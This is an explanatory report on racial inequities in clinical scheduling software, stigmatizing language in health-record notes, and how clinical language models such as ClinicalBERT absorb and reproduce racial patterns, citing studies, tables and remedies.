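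Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain the method with five patients and four half-hour slots. The software gives the first and last slots to patients who are likely to come. It puts the two patients least likely to come in the second slot and another patient with a high no-show risk in the third. If both patients in the second slot arrive, one waits 30 minutes and the delay carries over to the third slot. The first patient never waits, and the last waits only if all three high-risk patients come.

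Double-booking the patients least likely to attend is efficient. If two patients each have a 50% chance of coming, and one's attendance doesn't affect the other's, both will arrive 25% of the time, compared with 81% for two patients who each have a 90% chance. But the patients with the most trouble getting to the clinic then wait longest when they do get there.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues examined this problem in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2019), using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show risk than other patients. The usual scheduling method made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others.

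Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer* (2023) lists time off work, transport and childcare among the factors behind a patient's no-show probability, which Michele Samorani compares in the article to a credit score. The chart may show a missed visit without the reason, so a patient whose bus broke down and a patient who forgot can have the same entry, and a clinician may call either one noncompliant. The software counts the absence as evidence of risk the next time the patient books. A longer wait then makes the visit harder for someone paid by the hour, who may have to leave early or skip the next one. Shanklin and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop, although the scheduling experiments did not measure one.

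These labels can be entirely correct, unlike those in the sepsis and diabetes examples. The patients did miss their appointments, and the software may predict accurately who will miss the next one. The harm comes from what the clinic does with the prediction, so better data would not prevent it.

The researchers therefore changed the software's objective, the quantity it tries to make as small as possible. The usual objective is a weighted sum:

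cost = patients' waiting time + doctor's idle time + doctor's overtime

The race-aware version replaces the first term of the objective function with the waiting time of the racial group whose expected wait is longest, so the software can no longer improve its result by shifting waiting time onto Black patients. Shanklin and colleagues compare this version with three other remedies. The last column of the table shows how much worse each schedule performed than the usual one on the usual objective function.

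| Method | Extra waiting time for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | About 30% | None |
| No individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predictions without social and economic features | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

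Removing zip code, marital status and employment status left a third of the gap, because past absences also differ by race. The race-aware objective did better on both counts, but it uses race openly, which some clinics will be reluctant to do. Shanklin and colleagues thought in 2022 that US regulators were unlikely to prohibit this in scheduling, but acknowledged that the law varies by use and place. A clinic would therefore need current legal advice, and would also need to measure its own waiting times, since these results come from one clinic's data.

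Researchers are still developing predictive double-booking. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software that learns by trial and error, and cites earlier studies in which schedules based on individual predictions outperformed uniform overbooking. Those results give clinics an incentive to adopt such schedules.

### What adjusting for neighborhood can hide

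When researchers find a racial gap, they often adjust for income or neighborhood by comparing Black and White patients who are alike in those respects. Even if the gap then disappears, racism may have contributed to it by affecting where people live and what they earn.

Suppose landlords and lenders in a city long kept Black families out of the districts with good bus service. A clinic there has 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients, each with one scheduled visit. Patients of either race miss 10% of visits if they live near a bus route and 30% if they don't.

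| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Live near a bus route | 300 | 800 |
| Live far from one | 700 | 200 |
| Missed visits, near | 30 | 80 |
| Missed visits, far | 210 | 60 |
| All missed visits | 240 (24%) | 140 (14%) |

Black patients miss 10 percentage points more of their visits. After adjustment for neighborhood the gap is zero, because Black and White residents of the same district miss visits equally often. The whole gap comes from where people live:

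(70% − 20%) × (30% − 10%) = 10 percentage points

In this city, housing discrimination caused that difference, so adjusting for neighborhood removes the effect of racism from the comparison. Statisticians call neighborhood a mediator here because it is a step on the path from cause to outcome.

The adjusted figure compares patients from the same district, so it is useful to a manager who wants to know whether the clinic's own staff treat Black and White patients differently. A city deciding where to run buses needs the unadjusted gap. In a real city, that gap wouldn't reflect racism alone, because factors such as age and recent immigration also affect where people live.

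Ellenbogen and colleagues found that Black emergency patients had lower odds of getting a diagnostic test, even after adjustment for hospital, insurance and neighborhood income. Their result therefore leaves out any effect of racism that works through those three factors.

An audit of scheduling software could go wrong in the same way. The software treats patients with the same no-show risk alike, whatever their race. An auditor who adjusted waiting times for that risk might find little or no racial gap, even though Black patients waited 30% longer.

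### The case for using social information

A model without social information can overlook the people who most need help. If the data don't show that a patient is homeless, the model will probably underestimate his chance of returning to the hospital, and a program that selects patients by risk may leave him out. *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) argues that clinical datasets should ideally include social determinants because this has been shown to improve fairness for vulnerable groups. The paper cites a single source for this. Every study in its review of fairness research on clinical text used data from US hospitals, so the benefit is uncertain elsewhere.

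The scheduling results also count against simply deleting these variables, since doing so made the schedules worse and left Black patients waiting 10% longer.

Whether a social variable helps depends partly on the label the model is trained to predict. Lack of transport may raise a patient's score in a model that predicts illness, but may lower it in one that predicts spending, like the care-management algorithm, because people who can't reach a clinic spend less on care there. Adding the variable would then make the spending predictions more accurate but the selection of patients less fair.

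The effect of a no-show score also depends on what the clinic does with it. If the risk is high, staff could call the patient, offer a video visit or arrange a ride instead of double-booking the slot. The chance to offer such help is the strongest argument for collecting the data, but the help has to address the reason patients miss visits. I.M. Matters' *Transportation doesn't fix all no-show woes* (2018) describes a study led by Krisda Chaiyachati of the University of Pennsylvania, in which some patients were offered free rides. Those patients missed 36.5% of their appointments, compared with 36.7% for patients who got no offer. The result surprised Chaiyachati, because patients often blame missed visits on transport problems. The researchers then asked 45 patients why they missed appointments, and the answers suggested that transport was only part of the explanation.

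For now, many records are too incomplete for hospitals to use them to decide who gets help. At the National Academies workshop, Adler-Milstein cautioned against treating them as a reliable guide to who is eligible for social services. A hospital that offered housing support only to patients with a Z code would turn away most of the people who need it, including the man in the car if he had told only his doctor. The hospital could use codes and language models to find some patients early and still ask everyone else directly.

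## Doubt and blame in clinicians' notes

Clinicians often record a patient's circumstances in free text, and the same text can show what they think of the patient. When a patient has stopped taking insulin, the doctor might write that the patient could not afford it, or that the patient is noncompliant. Most of the American studies described here found more stigmatizing language in notes about Black patients than in those about White patients. In experiments, such wording has made other clinicians think less of a patient and treat the patient's pain less aggressively.

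### Three kinds of wording

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides stigmatizing language into three kinds. *Doubt* implies disbelief in what patients say about their symptoms or history. *Blame* attributes a missed treatment or a bad result to the patient's failings and leaves out obstacles such as cost or distance. *Maligning* uses stereotypes or degrading descriptions. The table gives some of the paper's paired examples, a few shortened. "ED" means emergency department.

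| Kind | Stigmatizing wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | insisting that his pain is "still a 10" | still has 10/10 pain |
| Doubt | poor effort with range of motion testing | range of motion testing limited by discomfort |
| Blame | noncompliant with his diuretics because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy | unable to take his diuretics consistently because of difficulty getting to the pharmacy |
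| Blame | frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early | sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed |
| Maligning | narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently | has 8 to 10 pain crises a year, which typically require opioids |
| Maligning | has decided, from a Google search, that he has fibromyalgia | believes, from his own research, that he may have fibromyalgia |

In a clinician's note, "insists" suggests disbelief more strongly than "reports", but even "reports" presents the pain as the patient's claim. *Beyond Words*, which describes exercises for medical students, compares a patient "with 10/10 pain" to one "stating he has 10/10 pain". Researchers call words like "states" evidentials. They are often accurate, since doctors usually learn about pain from the patient, but they become a sign of bias when doctors use them more for one group than for another. A review, *Identifying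 stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, cites a study in which notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing such wording.

Other researchers define stigmatizing language differently. An earlier scheme, from *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, has five negative categories, including stereotypes of race or social class and portrayals of the patient as difficult. Depending on what they count as stigmatizing, researchers find such language in fewer than 1% of notes or in the records of half of all patients.

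### Doubt in 13 million notes

The largest study of doubt is *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025). It covers 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1,537,587 patients between 2016 and 2023 at a five-hospital health system in the mid-Atlantic United States.

Their software looked for two kinds of doubt. One was doubt about a patient's sincerity, shown by words such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant" or by a suggestion that the patient was faking illness or seeking drugs. The other was doubt about a patient's competence, mostly shown by the phrase "poor historian", which in medicine means someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness. The researchers also counted praise, such as "good historian".

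Language that undermined a patient's credibility appeared in 0.82% of notes, and language that supported it appeared in 0.26%. Before adjustment, about 1.1% of notes about Black patients and 0.7% of notes about White patients contained undermining language. The next table shows the odds for each group relative to White patients (1.00), adjusted for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, diagnoses of substance use disorder and severe mental illness, hospital department, and the clinician's role.

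| Patients | Any doubt | Doubt about sincerity | Doubt about competence | Support for credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The wording is rare, so an odds ratio of 1.29 means it was about 29% more common. Clinicians questioned Hispanic patients' sincerity less often, and their competence more often, than White patients', and these two differences nearly cancel out in the overall figure.

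Notes about Asian patients expressed less doubt and more praise. Beach and colleagues suggest that clinicians may expect a poor account from patients they perceive as foreign, and so remark on a clear one. If that is right, praise such as "good historian" can also reflect a stereotype. In another exception to the overall pattern, terms about drug seeking were less common in Black patients' notes than in other patients' notes, perhaps because clinicians know the stereotype and avoid the words. The data are not enough to test either explanation.

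### Other words and other hospitals

In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) looked mainly for blame and descriptions of difficult behavior. They searched 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center for 15 descriptors, such as "noncompliant", "aggressive" and "refused". All were history and physical notes, the long notes clinicians write when they first assess a patient. The odds of a negative descriptor were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. They were also higher for patients on Medicaid and for unmarried patients, and much lower in outpatient clinics, where doctors are under less pressure and often know the patient.

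The difference between the two studies' results doesn't show that bias was worse in Chicago than in the mid-Atlantic hospitals, because the studies counted different words in different kinds of notes. Sun and colleagues also used a statistical model that estimates odds for individual patients, which usually gives larger ratios than the population averages that Beach and colleagues estimated.

Results were more mixed for notes from childbirth. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,646 patients at two hospitals in the northeastern United States. Black patients were more likely than White patients to have stigmatizing language in their notes (54.9% against 46.7%), but also more likely to have positive language (64.9% against 58.6%). Much of the positive language described patients making their own decisions, such as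 declining an epidural. Clinicians may be overcorrecting for bias, though Hulchafo and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this in health care. Fewer differences were statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for medical risks such as preeclampsia. They also estimated race from names and addresses for the 45% of patients whose race was missing, which can blur differences between groups.

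Their definition of stigmatizing language was very broad. It covered a description of a patient as "unmarried" and "unemployed", which is obviously hurtful, but also an instruction never to sleep in bed with the baby, which many nurses would consider routine safety advice. Doubt about credibility, the subject of Beach and colleagues' study, appeared for only 16 patients.

An illness can also attract stigma. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, which doctors often treat with opioids, and most Americans who have it are Black. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) found negative descriptors in 15% of notes about these patients, compared with 7% for Black patients without the disease and 3% for patients who were not Black and had no diagnosis of sickle cell disease, chronic pain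 or opioid use disorder. The rate was 14% for patients with opioid use disorder but not sickle cell disease. Most of the sickle cell patients had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder, so clinicians may be mistaking treatment with opioids for addiction. The study uses the same Chicago records as Sun and colleagues, so it extends their result but does not independently confirm it.

In New York City's public hospitals, the racial difference was reversed. Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, searched 15 million notes for nine terms, such as "combative", "belligerent" and "hysterical". At least one term appeared in the notes of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. Illness and poverty were linked to much larger differences than race was. The share was 15.9% for patients who had been homeless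 and 15.3% for those with an alcohol or substance use disorder.

| Study | Wording counted | How common | Adjusted odds, Black compared with White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | Doubt about credibility | 0.82% of notes | 1.29 |
| Sun and colleagues | Blame and difficult behavior | 8.2% of patients | 2.54 |
| Hulchafo and colleagues | Four broad categories | 49.3% of patients | 1.16 |
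| Gogia and colleagues | Mostly difficult behavior | 0.6% of notes | about 0.8 |

The New York list leaves out "noncompliant", "refused" and "claims", so it provides little evidence about doubt or blame. It does show that a developer cannot assume every hospital's notes have the same racial pattern.

### How a phrase spreads through a chart

Hospital clinicians rarely write a note from scratch. EHR software lets them import text from earlier notes and edit it. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Michael Wang and colleagues in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes. Most of the rest came from earlier documentation.

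Suppose an emergency doctor writes "noncompliant with insulin" about a man who stopped taking it because he had run out of money. The admitting doctor copies the phrase into the patient's history, and three daily progress notes and the discharge summary repeat it, so one hurried judgment now appears in six notes. If the man comes back next year, a new doctor may start from that summary, and nobody will have had to ask why he stopped taking insulin.

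Copying also complicates research, because anyone who counts the six notes as six observations will overstate how many clinicians formed that opinion. A model trained on the notes would receive the sentence six times. Beach and colleagues grouped notes by patient and clinician, which accounts for doctors who repeat their own phrases but not for those who copy a colleague's, so their estimates may be slightly less precise than they appear. Sun and colleagues warn that negative descriptors in admission notes are likely to spread through copying, but they did not trace individual phrases.

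Patients read the notes too, because US law now gives them online access. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites a survey in which 10% of patients felt judged or offended by what they read. In another study, 19% said they would avoid future appointments if their doctor used stigmatizing language about them. Missed appointments leave gaps in the record, so stigmatizing language in a note can reduce the data later collected about that patient.

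### Experiments on readers

*Do Words Matter?* (Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the wording of a patient's notes changes treatment. The study randomly gave 413 medical students and residents (doctors in training) one of two notes about the same hypothetical patient, a 28-year-old Black man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department in pain. Because the patient was Black in both notes, the experiment tested the effect of wording, not race.

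Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) quotes some of the paired sentences. In the neutral note, the man had spent the afternoon with friends and his girlfriend was by his side. In the stigmatizing note, he had been "hanging out with friends outside McDonald's" and his girlfriend was "lying on the bed with shoes on".

On a scale from 7 to 35 measuring attitudes toward the patient, trainees who read the stigmatizing note averaged 20.6, compared with 25.6 for those who read the neutral one. The residents also chose his pain treatment, which the researchers scored from 2 to 7 for intensity. Treatment scores averaged 5.56 with the stigmatizing note and 6.22 with the neutral one. Trainees who recognized the language as stigmatizing still tended to think less of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively.

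The two notes differed slightly in content, however. In the stigmatizing note, "He is in obvious distress" became "He appears to be in distress", which a reader could reasonably take as a weaker finding. That note also replaced the number of his pain crises with a remark that he was in the department frequently. The effect may therefore come partly from missing information and partly from tone. Real notes can lose information in the same way, so the difference in content matters more for explaining the result than for judging the harm.

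Spoken language can have similar effects. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) played recorded handoffs, the briefings doctors give when passing patients to a colleague, to 169 trainees at two medical centers. The researchers adapted the biased versions from real handoffs about Black patients. Trainees had less positive attitudes toward the patients after hearing the biased versions. They answered a question about the patient's care correctly 88% of the time after biased versions and 92% of the time after neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

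Recall was clearly lower only for handoffs that blamed the patient or a parent, at 77% against 93% for the neutral versions. In one of these, the speaker said the patient could eat "if she's bugging you", while the neutral version was an instruction to order her a diet. The neutral instruction was also clearer, which may explain part of the difference.

Evidence about real patients is weaker. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* found 23% to 60% higher odds of adverse birth outcomes, such as heavy bleeding, among patients with stigmatizing language in their notes. Either could have caused the other, since a long and difficult birth produces more notes and more opportunities for conflict. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* found no significant difference in cost,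 readmission, leaving against medical advice or starting addiction medication between hospital stays with and without such language. It covered only 221 stays, and most of the stigmatizing language was the term "abuse", so it could easily have missed an effect of harsher wording.

### Rare words, sicker patients and accurate descriptions

Wording that is rare in notes can still matter, because most patients have many notes. In New York, 0.6% of notes contained a listed term, but 3.1% of patients had at least one such term in their record. The wording is also concentrated among certain patients, such as those with sickle cell disease.

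Beach and colleagues call their 0.82% the tip of an iceberg because they searched for only a few explicit terms. They left out evidentials and quotation marks because clinicians often use these without expressing doubt. Clinicians also use them to express doubt, so 0.82% is plausibly an undercount, but the size of the undercount is unknown.

Differences in illness and setting explain part of the racial gap. In Beach and colleagues' data, 17.6% of notes about Black patients came from emergency departments, compared with 9.5% of notes about White patients. Substance use disorder was more common in notes about Black patients. Adjusting for all measured factors reduced the odds ratio for doubt about sincerity from 1.65 to 1.16. The odds ratio for doubt about competence hardly changed (1.46 before adjustment, 1.50 after), so these factors do not account for that gap. When Sun and colleagues, in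 Chicago, excluded patients diagnosed with delirium, substance use or other mental and behavioral conditions, the odds ratio for Black patients rose slightly, to 2.88.

Adjusting for insurance and chronic illness can also remove some of the effect of structural racism, because both partly result from it, like the neighborhoods in the missed-appointment example. Sun and colleagues published unadjusted figures for this reason. Diagnoses can be biased too. The sickle cell study acknowledges that doctors may be quicker to diagnose opioid use disorder in Black patients.

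Some unflattering descriptions are accurate. Patients sometimes lie or misremember, and a later doctor may need to know. Beach and colleagues accept this. They are concerned with the difference between groups, and say that nobody can conclude from one of these words that a particular clinician is biased.

Precise wording can often resolve the conflict. The next doctor cannot tell from "poor historian" whether the patient was confused, spoke another language or was repeatedly interrupted during a ten-minute visit. Beach and colleagues suggest "patient is uncertain of some details" instead. In Huang and colleagues' example, the neutral version of "noncompliant" is also more useful, because it describes a problem that the clinic might solve.

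Some neutral rewordings are no better than the original. Changing "overuses oxycodone" to "requires more oxycodone than prescribed" replaces one judgment with another, since the writer may not know how much the patient requires. "Takes more oxycodone than prescribed" would state the fact and keep the safety warning.

### Detecting stigmatizing language with software

Thirteen million notes are too many to read by hand, so researchers use software. The simplest tool is a word list, which ignores context. For example, Sun and colleagues' descriptors also matched "non-compliant balloon", a piece of surgical equipment, and "non-adherent bandage".

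Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, used a list of 55 positive and negative terms to extract passages from childbirth notes in New York and discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. Clinicians judged 54% of the New York passages and 60% of the Boston passages neutral in context. "Difficult", for example, could describe a delivery or a patient.

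Two other methods take the surrounding words into account. In fine-tuning, developers train a language model further on passages that people have labeled, which turns it into a specialized classifier. In prompting, they give a general model instructions and perhaps a few examples. The table shows F1 scores from two studies. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms.

| Study | Method | F1 |
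|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Prompted, no examples | 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompted, 32 examples | 0.90 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuned on 3,543 examples | 0.93 |
| Landi and colleagues | Prompted, no examples | 0.34 |
| Landi and colleagues | Prompted, with the suspect word pointed out | 0.78 |
| Landi and colleagues | Prompted, with improved instructions and examples | 0.84 |
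| Landi and colleagues | Fine-tuned clinical model | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning performed best in both studies, but their scores are not comparable. In Chen and colleagues' data, 64% of the sentences were stigmatizing, so a program that flagged every sentence would score 0.78. Landi and colleagues' models had to assign one of three labels (stigmatizing, positive or neutral), which makes a high score harder to get by guessing. Their best classifier was about 200 times smaller than the largest model they prompted, so a hospital could run it cheaply.

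The advantage of fine-tuning can disappear on a different set of notes. The classifier that scored 0.96 on New York childbirth notes scored 0.66 on the Boston notes, which came from other specialties. A model trained on the more varied Boston notes fell less, from 0.80 to 0.71, when tested on the New York notes.

Small prompted models can fail badly. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two that run on a desktop computer. The best setup classified 70.2% of 3,643 notes correctly. It caught 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but also flagged more than half of the others, sometimes mistaking a neutral account of a complicated illness for a judgment. Without examples, the smaller model found only 2% to 4% of the stigmatizing notes. These results are little evidence of how the largest models now available would perform, since those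 are far more capable than any these three studies tested.

A detector can also work better for some patients than for others. Beach and colleagues considered this unlikely for their own software and argued that errors spread evenly across groups would make the racial gap look smaller than it is. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuned classifiers performed less evenly across sex, age and racial groups than models prompted with up to 16 examples of each class. The finding is tentative because some of the groups were small (the whole dataset had 125 sentences about Asian patients), but it is still a good reason to check a detector's errors by race before using it to measure racial bias.

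Every detector also reproduces the judgment of the people who labeled its examples. Clinicians did the labeling in Landi and colleagues' study, and patients might have marked different sentences.

### Changing how clinicians write

New York's public hospitals have started with the text that software inserts automatically. In a pilot, they are changing "substance abuse" to "substance misuse" in commonly used note templates and screening forms, and tracking progress with the same word search used in the study. This change is quick because clinicians do not have to remember it. A training campaign addresses the wording clinicians choose themselves.

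Medical schools teach the subject too. *When Words Shape Care* describes a session in which first-year students practice replacing biased phrases. In *Motivating change in resident language use through narrative medicine workshops*, residents said they had become more aware of their own wording after discussing medical language in workshops. But awareness did not protect the trainees in Goddu and colleagues' experiment, and the residents' self-reports do not establish that their notes improved. *There’s a lot of people who love them*, a study of words for people who use drugs, found a few clinicians who doubted that wording matters if the treatment is up to standard.

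*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatizing language in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes, and less often in notes by more experienced physicians, which suggests that experience may help. But in the 2018 experiment, residents had more negative attitudes toward the patient than medical students did, possibly because they had picked up their seniors' habits.

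Software could warn clinicians as they type. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes plans for a system to find and reduce such wording in home care notes. Hulchafo and colleagues caution that clinicians may feel watched, and that removing words will not remove the bias behind them. A doctor who learns to write "reports" instead of "claims" may still disbelieve the patient and prescribe too little pain relief. The note would then look neutral, but the prescription in the same record would still reflect the doubt. A hospital that rewrites its templates should therefore also compare the pain treatment that Black and White patients receive.

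## What language models absorb from clinical notes

A clinician's wording can influence software as well as other clinicians. Language models trained on millions of clinical notes learn which words tend to appear together, including words that appear together because of how clinicians treat or describe Black patients. The models can learn these patterns without being given a patient's race. Much of the research uses ClinicalBERT, a small 2019 model that is far weaker than current systems but easy for outsiders to examine.

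### Predicting hidden words

Google trained BERT, its 2018 language model, on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Clinical notes often use abbreviations, such as "htn" for hypertension, and incomplete sentences, so in 2019 two teams trained BERT further on notes. Both models became known as ClinicalBERT. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (*ClinicalBERT*, 2019) built theirs to predict which patients would return to the hospital. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (*Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, 2019) released a general version for other researchers to adapt. Both teams used MIMIC-III, a research database with about two million notes on intensive care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

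Training software splits sentences from the notes into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and hides some of them (15% in Alsentzer and colleagues' version). The model represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using the others in the passage, giving some more weight than others. This step, called attention, lets a word at the start of a passage affect the prediction for a hidden token near the end. For each hidden token, the model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

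Suppose the software hides "refused" in the sentence "patient refused his insulin". If the model gives that word a probability of 10%, the penalty is −ln(0.10), or about 2.3. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty. If the probability later rises to 20%, the penalty falls to 1.6. After millions of adjustments, the model is good at filling in hidden words in notes. The version by Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath predicted 85.7% of hidden tokens correctly, compared with 49.5% for ordinary BERT.

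To turn this into a medical prediction, a developer fine-tunes the model with an added final layer. For readmission within 30 days, that layer is:

P(readmitted) = σ(W × h)

Here h is the list of numbers the model uses to summarize the text, W is a set of weights, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If h contains information about a patient's race, the final layer can use it.

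A language model can learn a racial pattern from clinical notes without using the race field in patients' records. Suppose nurses write "refused" in 3% of notes that mention sickle cell disease and 1.5% of other notes. The model can reduce its prediction error in training by giving "refused" a higher probability whenever "sickle" appears nearby. Most Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, so the model would predict "refused" more often in notes about a mostly Black group of patients. Deleting the race field would not change this.

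### Recovering race from redacted notes

Real notes contain many such clues. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, collected nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,000 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York, all of whom identified as Black or White. They deleted words that state a patient's race, such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes, they also removed neighborhoods, area codes and hospital names that could reveal it. They then trained models to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

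The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York (0.5 is chance). It combined two methods that are simpler than language models and count words without regard to their order, so much of the racial information must be in the vocabulary. The table gives some of the most predictive words.

| Subject | Predicted that the patient was Black | Predicted that the patient was White |
|---|---|---|
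| Illness | sickle, asthma, hypertension | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | mongolian (an old name for a birthmark) | reddened, pale, bruising, rash |
| Personal life | Baptist, Bible | husband, Russian, kosher |

Many of these words reflect who the patients were. The words about skin are more worrying, because a nurse should record bruising or redness in any patient, and intensive care patients who cannot move are at risk of skin damage. Nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin, though Adam and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish this. Marriage rates do not fully explain the difference in how often "husband" appears, because the word was in the Boston notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women.

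Some words can express either a judgment or a plain description, depending on the phrase. The phrase "very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients in Boston. "Difficult stick", meaning that a patient's veins are hard to find with a needle, was also more common for Black patients (2.4% against 1.1%). A model that counts single words would treat the two uses of "difficult" alike.

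Further redaction would not stop models from inferring race. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC in Boston fell only to 0.73. They also fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, to predict race. In several cases, it changed its prediction from Black to White when they added a positive description of the patient's family, such as "loving and caring".

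Physicians could not do the same task. The researchers showed ten redacted Boston notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and said that about three-quarters of their answers were complete guesses. The researchers had deliberately chosen four notes the model classified correctly, four it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model did no better than chance on those ten notes either, and the survey does not show that it outperforms physicians. The survey does suggest that a doctor who reviewed a model's input would probably not notice the racial clues in it.

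To test whether these clues could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that required treatment, such as acute pain, and invented biased treatment decisions in which, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients were treated. They then trained a model to predict treatment from the redacted notes and the assigned condition.

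With this 10-point gap in the training data, the model recommended treatment about 3 percentage points less often for Black patients. With a 30-point gap, the difference was nearly 10 points. The researchers had assigned the condition at random, so the model could only have picked up the disparity through racial clues in the notes.

The model reproduced about a third of the bias, probably because it could infer race only imperfectly. A model that extracted more information from the text might reproduce more. The one-third figure is not an estimate for any hospital, because the treatment decisions were invented and real decisions also depend on symptoms and other facts in the notes.

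The risk also depends on the kind of text. Pathology reports describe tissue under a microscope, so their writers have little reason to mention a patient's husband or church. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, the features that helped a model identify where a cancer began barely overlapped with those that predicted race. Removing the overlapping features changed performance by at most 1.1 percentage points for White, Black and Asian patients. The smaller groups had too few patients for a precise result.

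### Inferring race to check for unequal treatment

A hospital with incomplete race data could use the same clues to check whether its models work equally well for everyone. In a study published in February 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues in Toronto tested how accurately and evenly language models can infer race from notes. UHN, the hospital network where Abulibdeh works, summarizes the comparison in *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*. Some of the models were transformers, like BERT, which treat text as one continuous sequence. A hierarchical model that followed the layered structure of a medical record was more accurate and fairer.

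*Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, an essay about the study, explains why the structure of a patient's record matters. Sentences belong to notes, notes belong to visits, and visits are spread over years. A model that ignores this structure can lose information that matters more for some patients than for others. Some of the models that treated the record as undivided text drifted toward predicting the majority group.

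The researchers also added a training penalty for differences in error rates between racial groups. This made some transformers considerably fairer but left other models unstable or less accurate, and gaps remained across combinations of race, sex and age. Group size did not fully explain the gaps, which also varied with what clinicians wrote down and for whom.

If race is hardest to infer for patients with sparse notes, an audit that relies on inferred race will miss or misclassify some of the people whose care most needs checking. The essay acknowledges that inferring race can reinforce harmful categories, but argues that ignoring race leaves inequities unmeasured. This is a reasonable case for using inferred race to study groups, as with estimates from surnames and addresses, provided that the hospital first checks the inferences against self-reported race in a sample of patients.

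### Performance gaps in an early clinical model

Researchers began testing language models trained on clinical notes for unequal performance soon after ClinicalBERT appeared. For *Hurtful Words* (2020), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained SciBERT further on MIMIC-III notes. In the paper's opening example, the original SciBERT, before this further training, completed a sentence about where a patient who "became belligerent and violent" was sent. It filled in "hospital" for a White patient and "prison" for a Black one. The original model had learned from scientific papers, so the hospital notes cannot have caused this difference.

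The researchers used the version trained on notes for 57 prediction tasks, one to predict death in the hospital and the rest to identify diagnoses. They focused mainly on recall, the share of true cases that a model finds. The table shows how many tasks had a statistically significant recall gap between each group and the group that differed from it most.

| Group | Tasks with a significant gap | Share of those tasks that favored the group |
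|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 75% |
| Black | 5 | 20% |
| Hispanic | 7 | 0% |
| Asian | 8 | 62% |
| Medicare | 33 | 85% |
| Medicaid | 20 | 20% |

Most tasks showed no significant racial gap in recall. With 57 tests, about three would look significant by chance at the usual threshold, but many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. The large gaps by insurance may partly reflect age and illness, since most people on Medicare are 65 or older. The researchers treated billing diagnoses as the correct labels, so the model was not penalized for missing an illness that doctors had also missed.

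Zhang and colleagues then used adversarial training to try to remove information about patients' groups from the model. They trained a second network to predict a patient's gender from the model's internal numbers, and penalized the model whenever the prediction was correct. The number of tasks with a significant gender gap in recall fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly identified as healthy, stayed at 20. After this training, a new classifier could still recover information about patients' groups from the model's internal numbers. Attempts with ethnicity, language and insurance had similar results.

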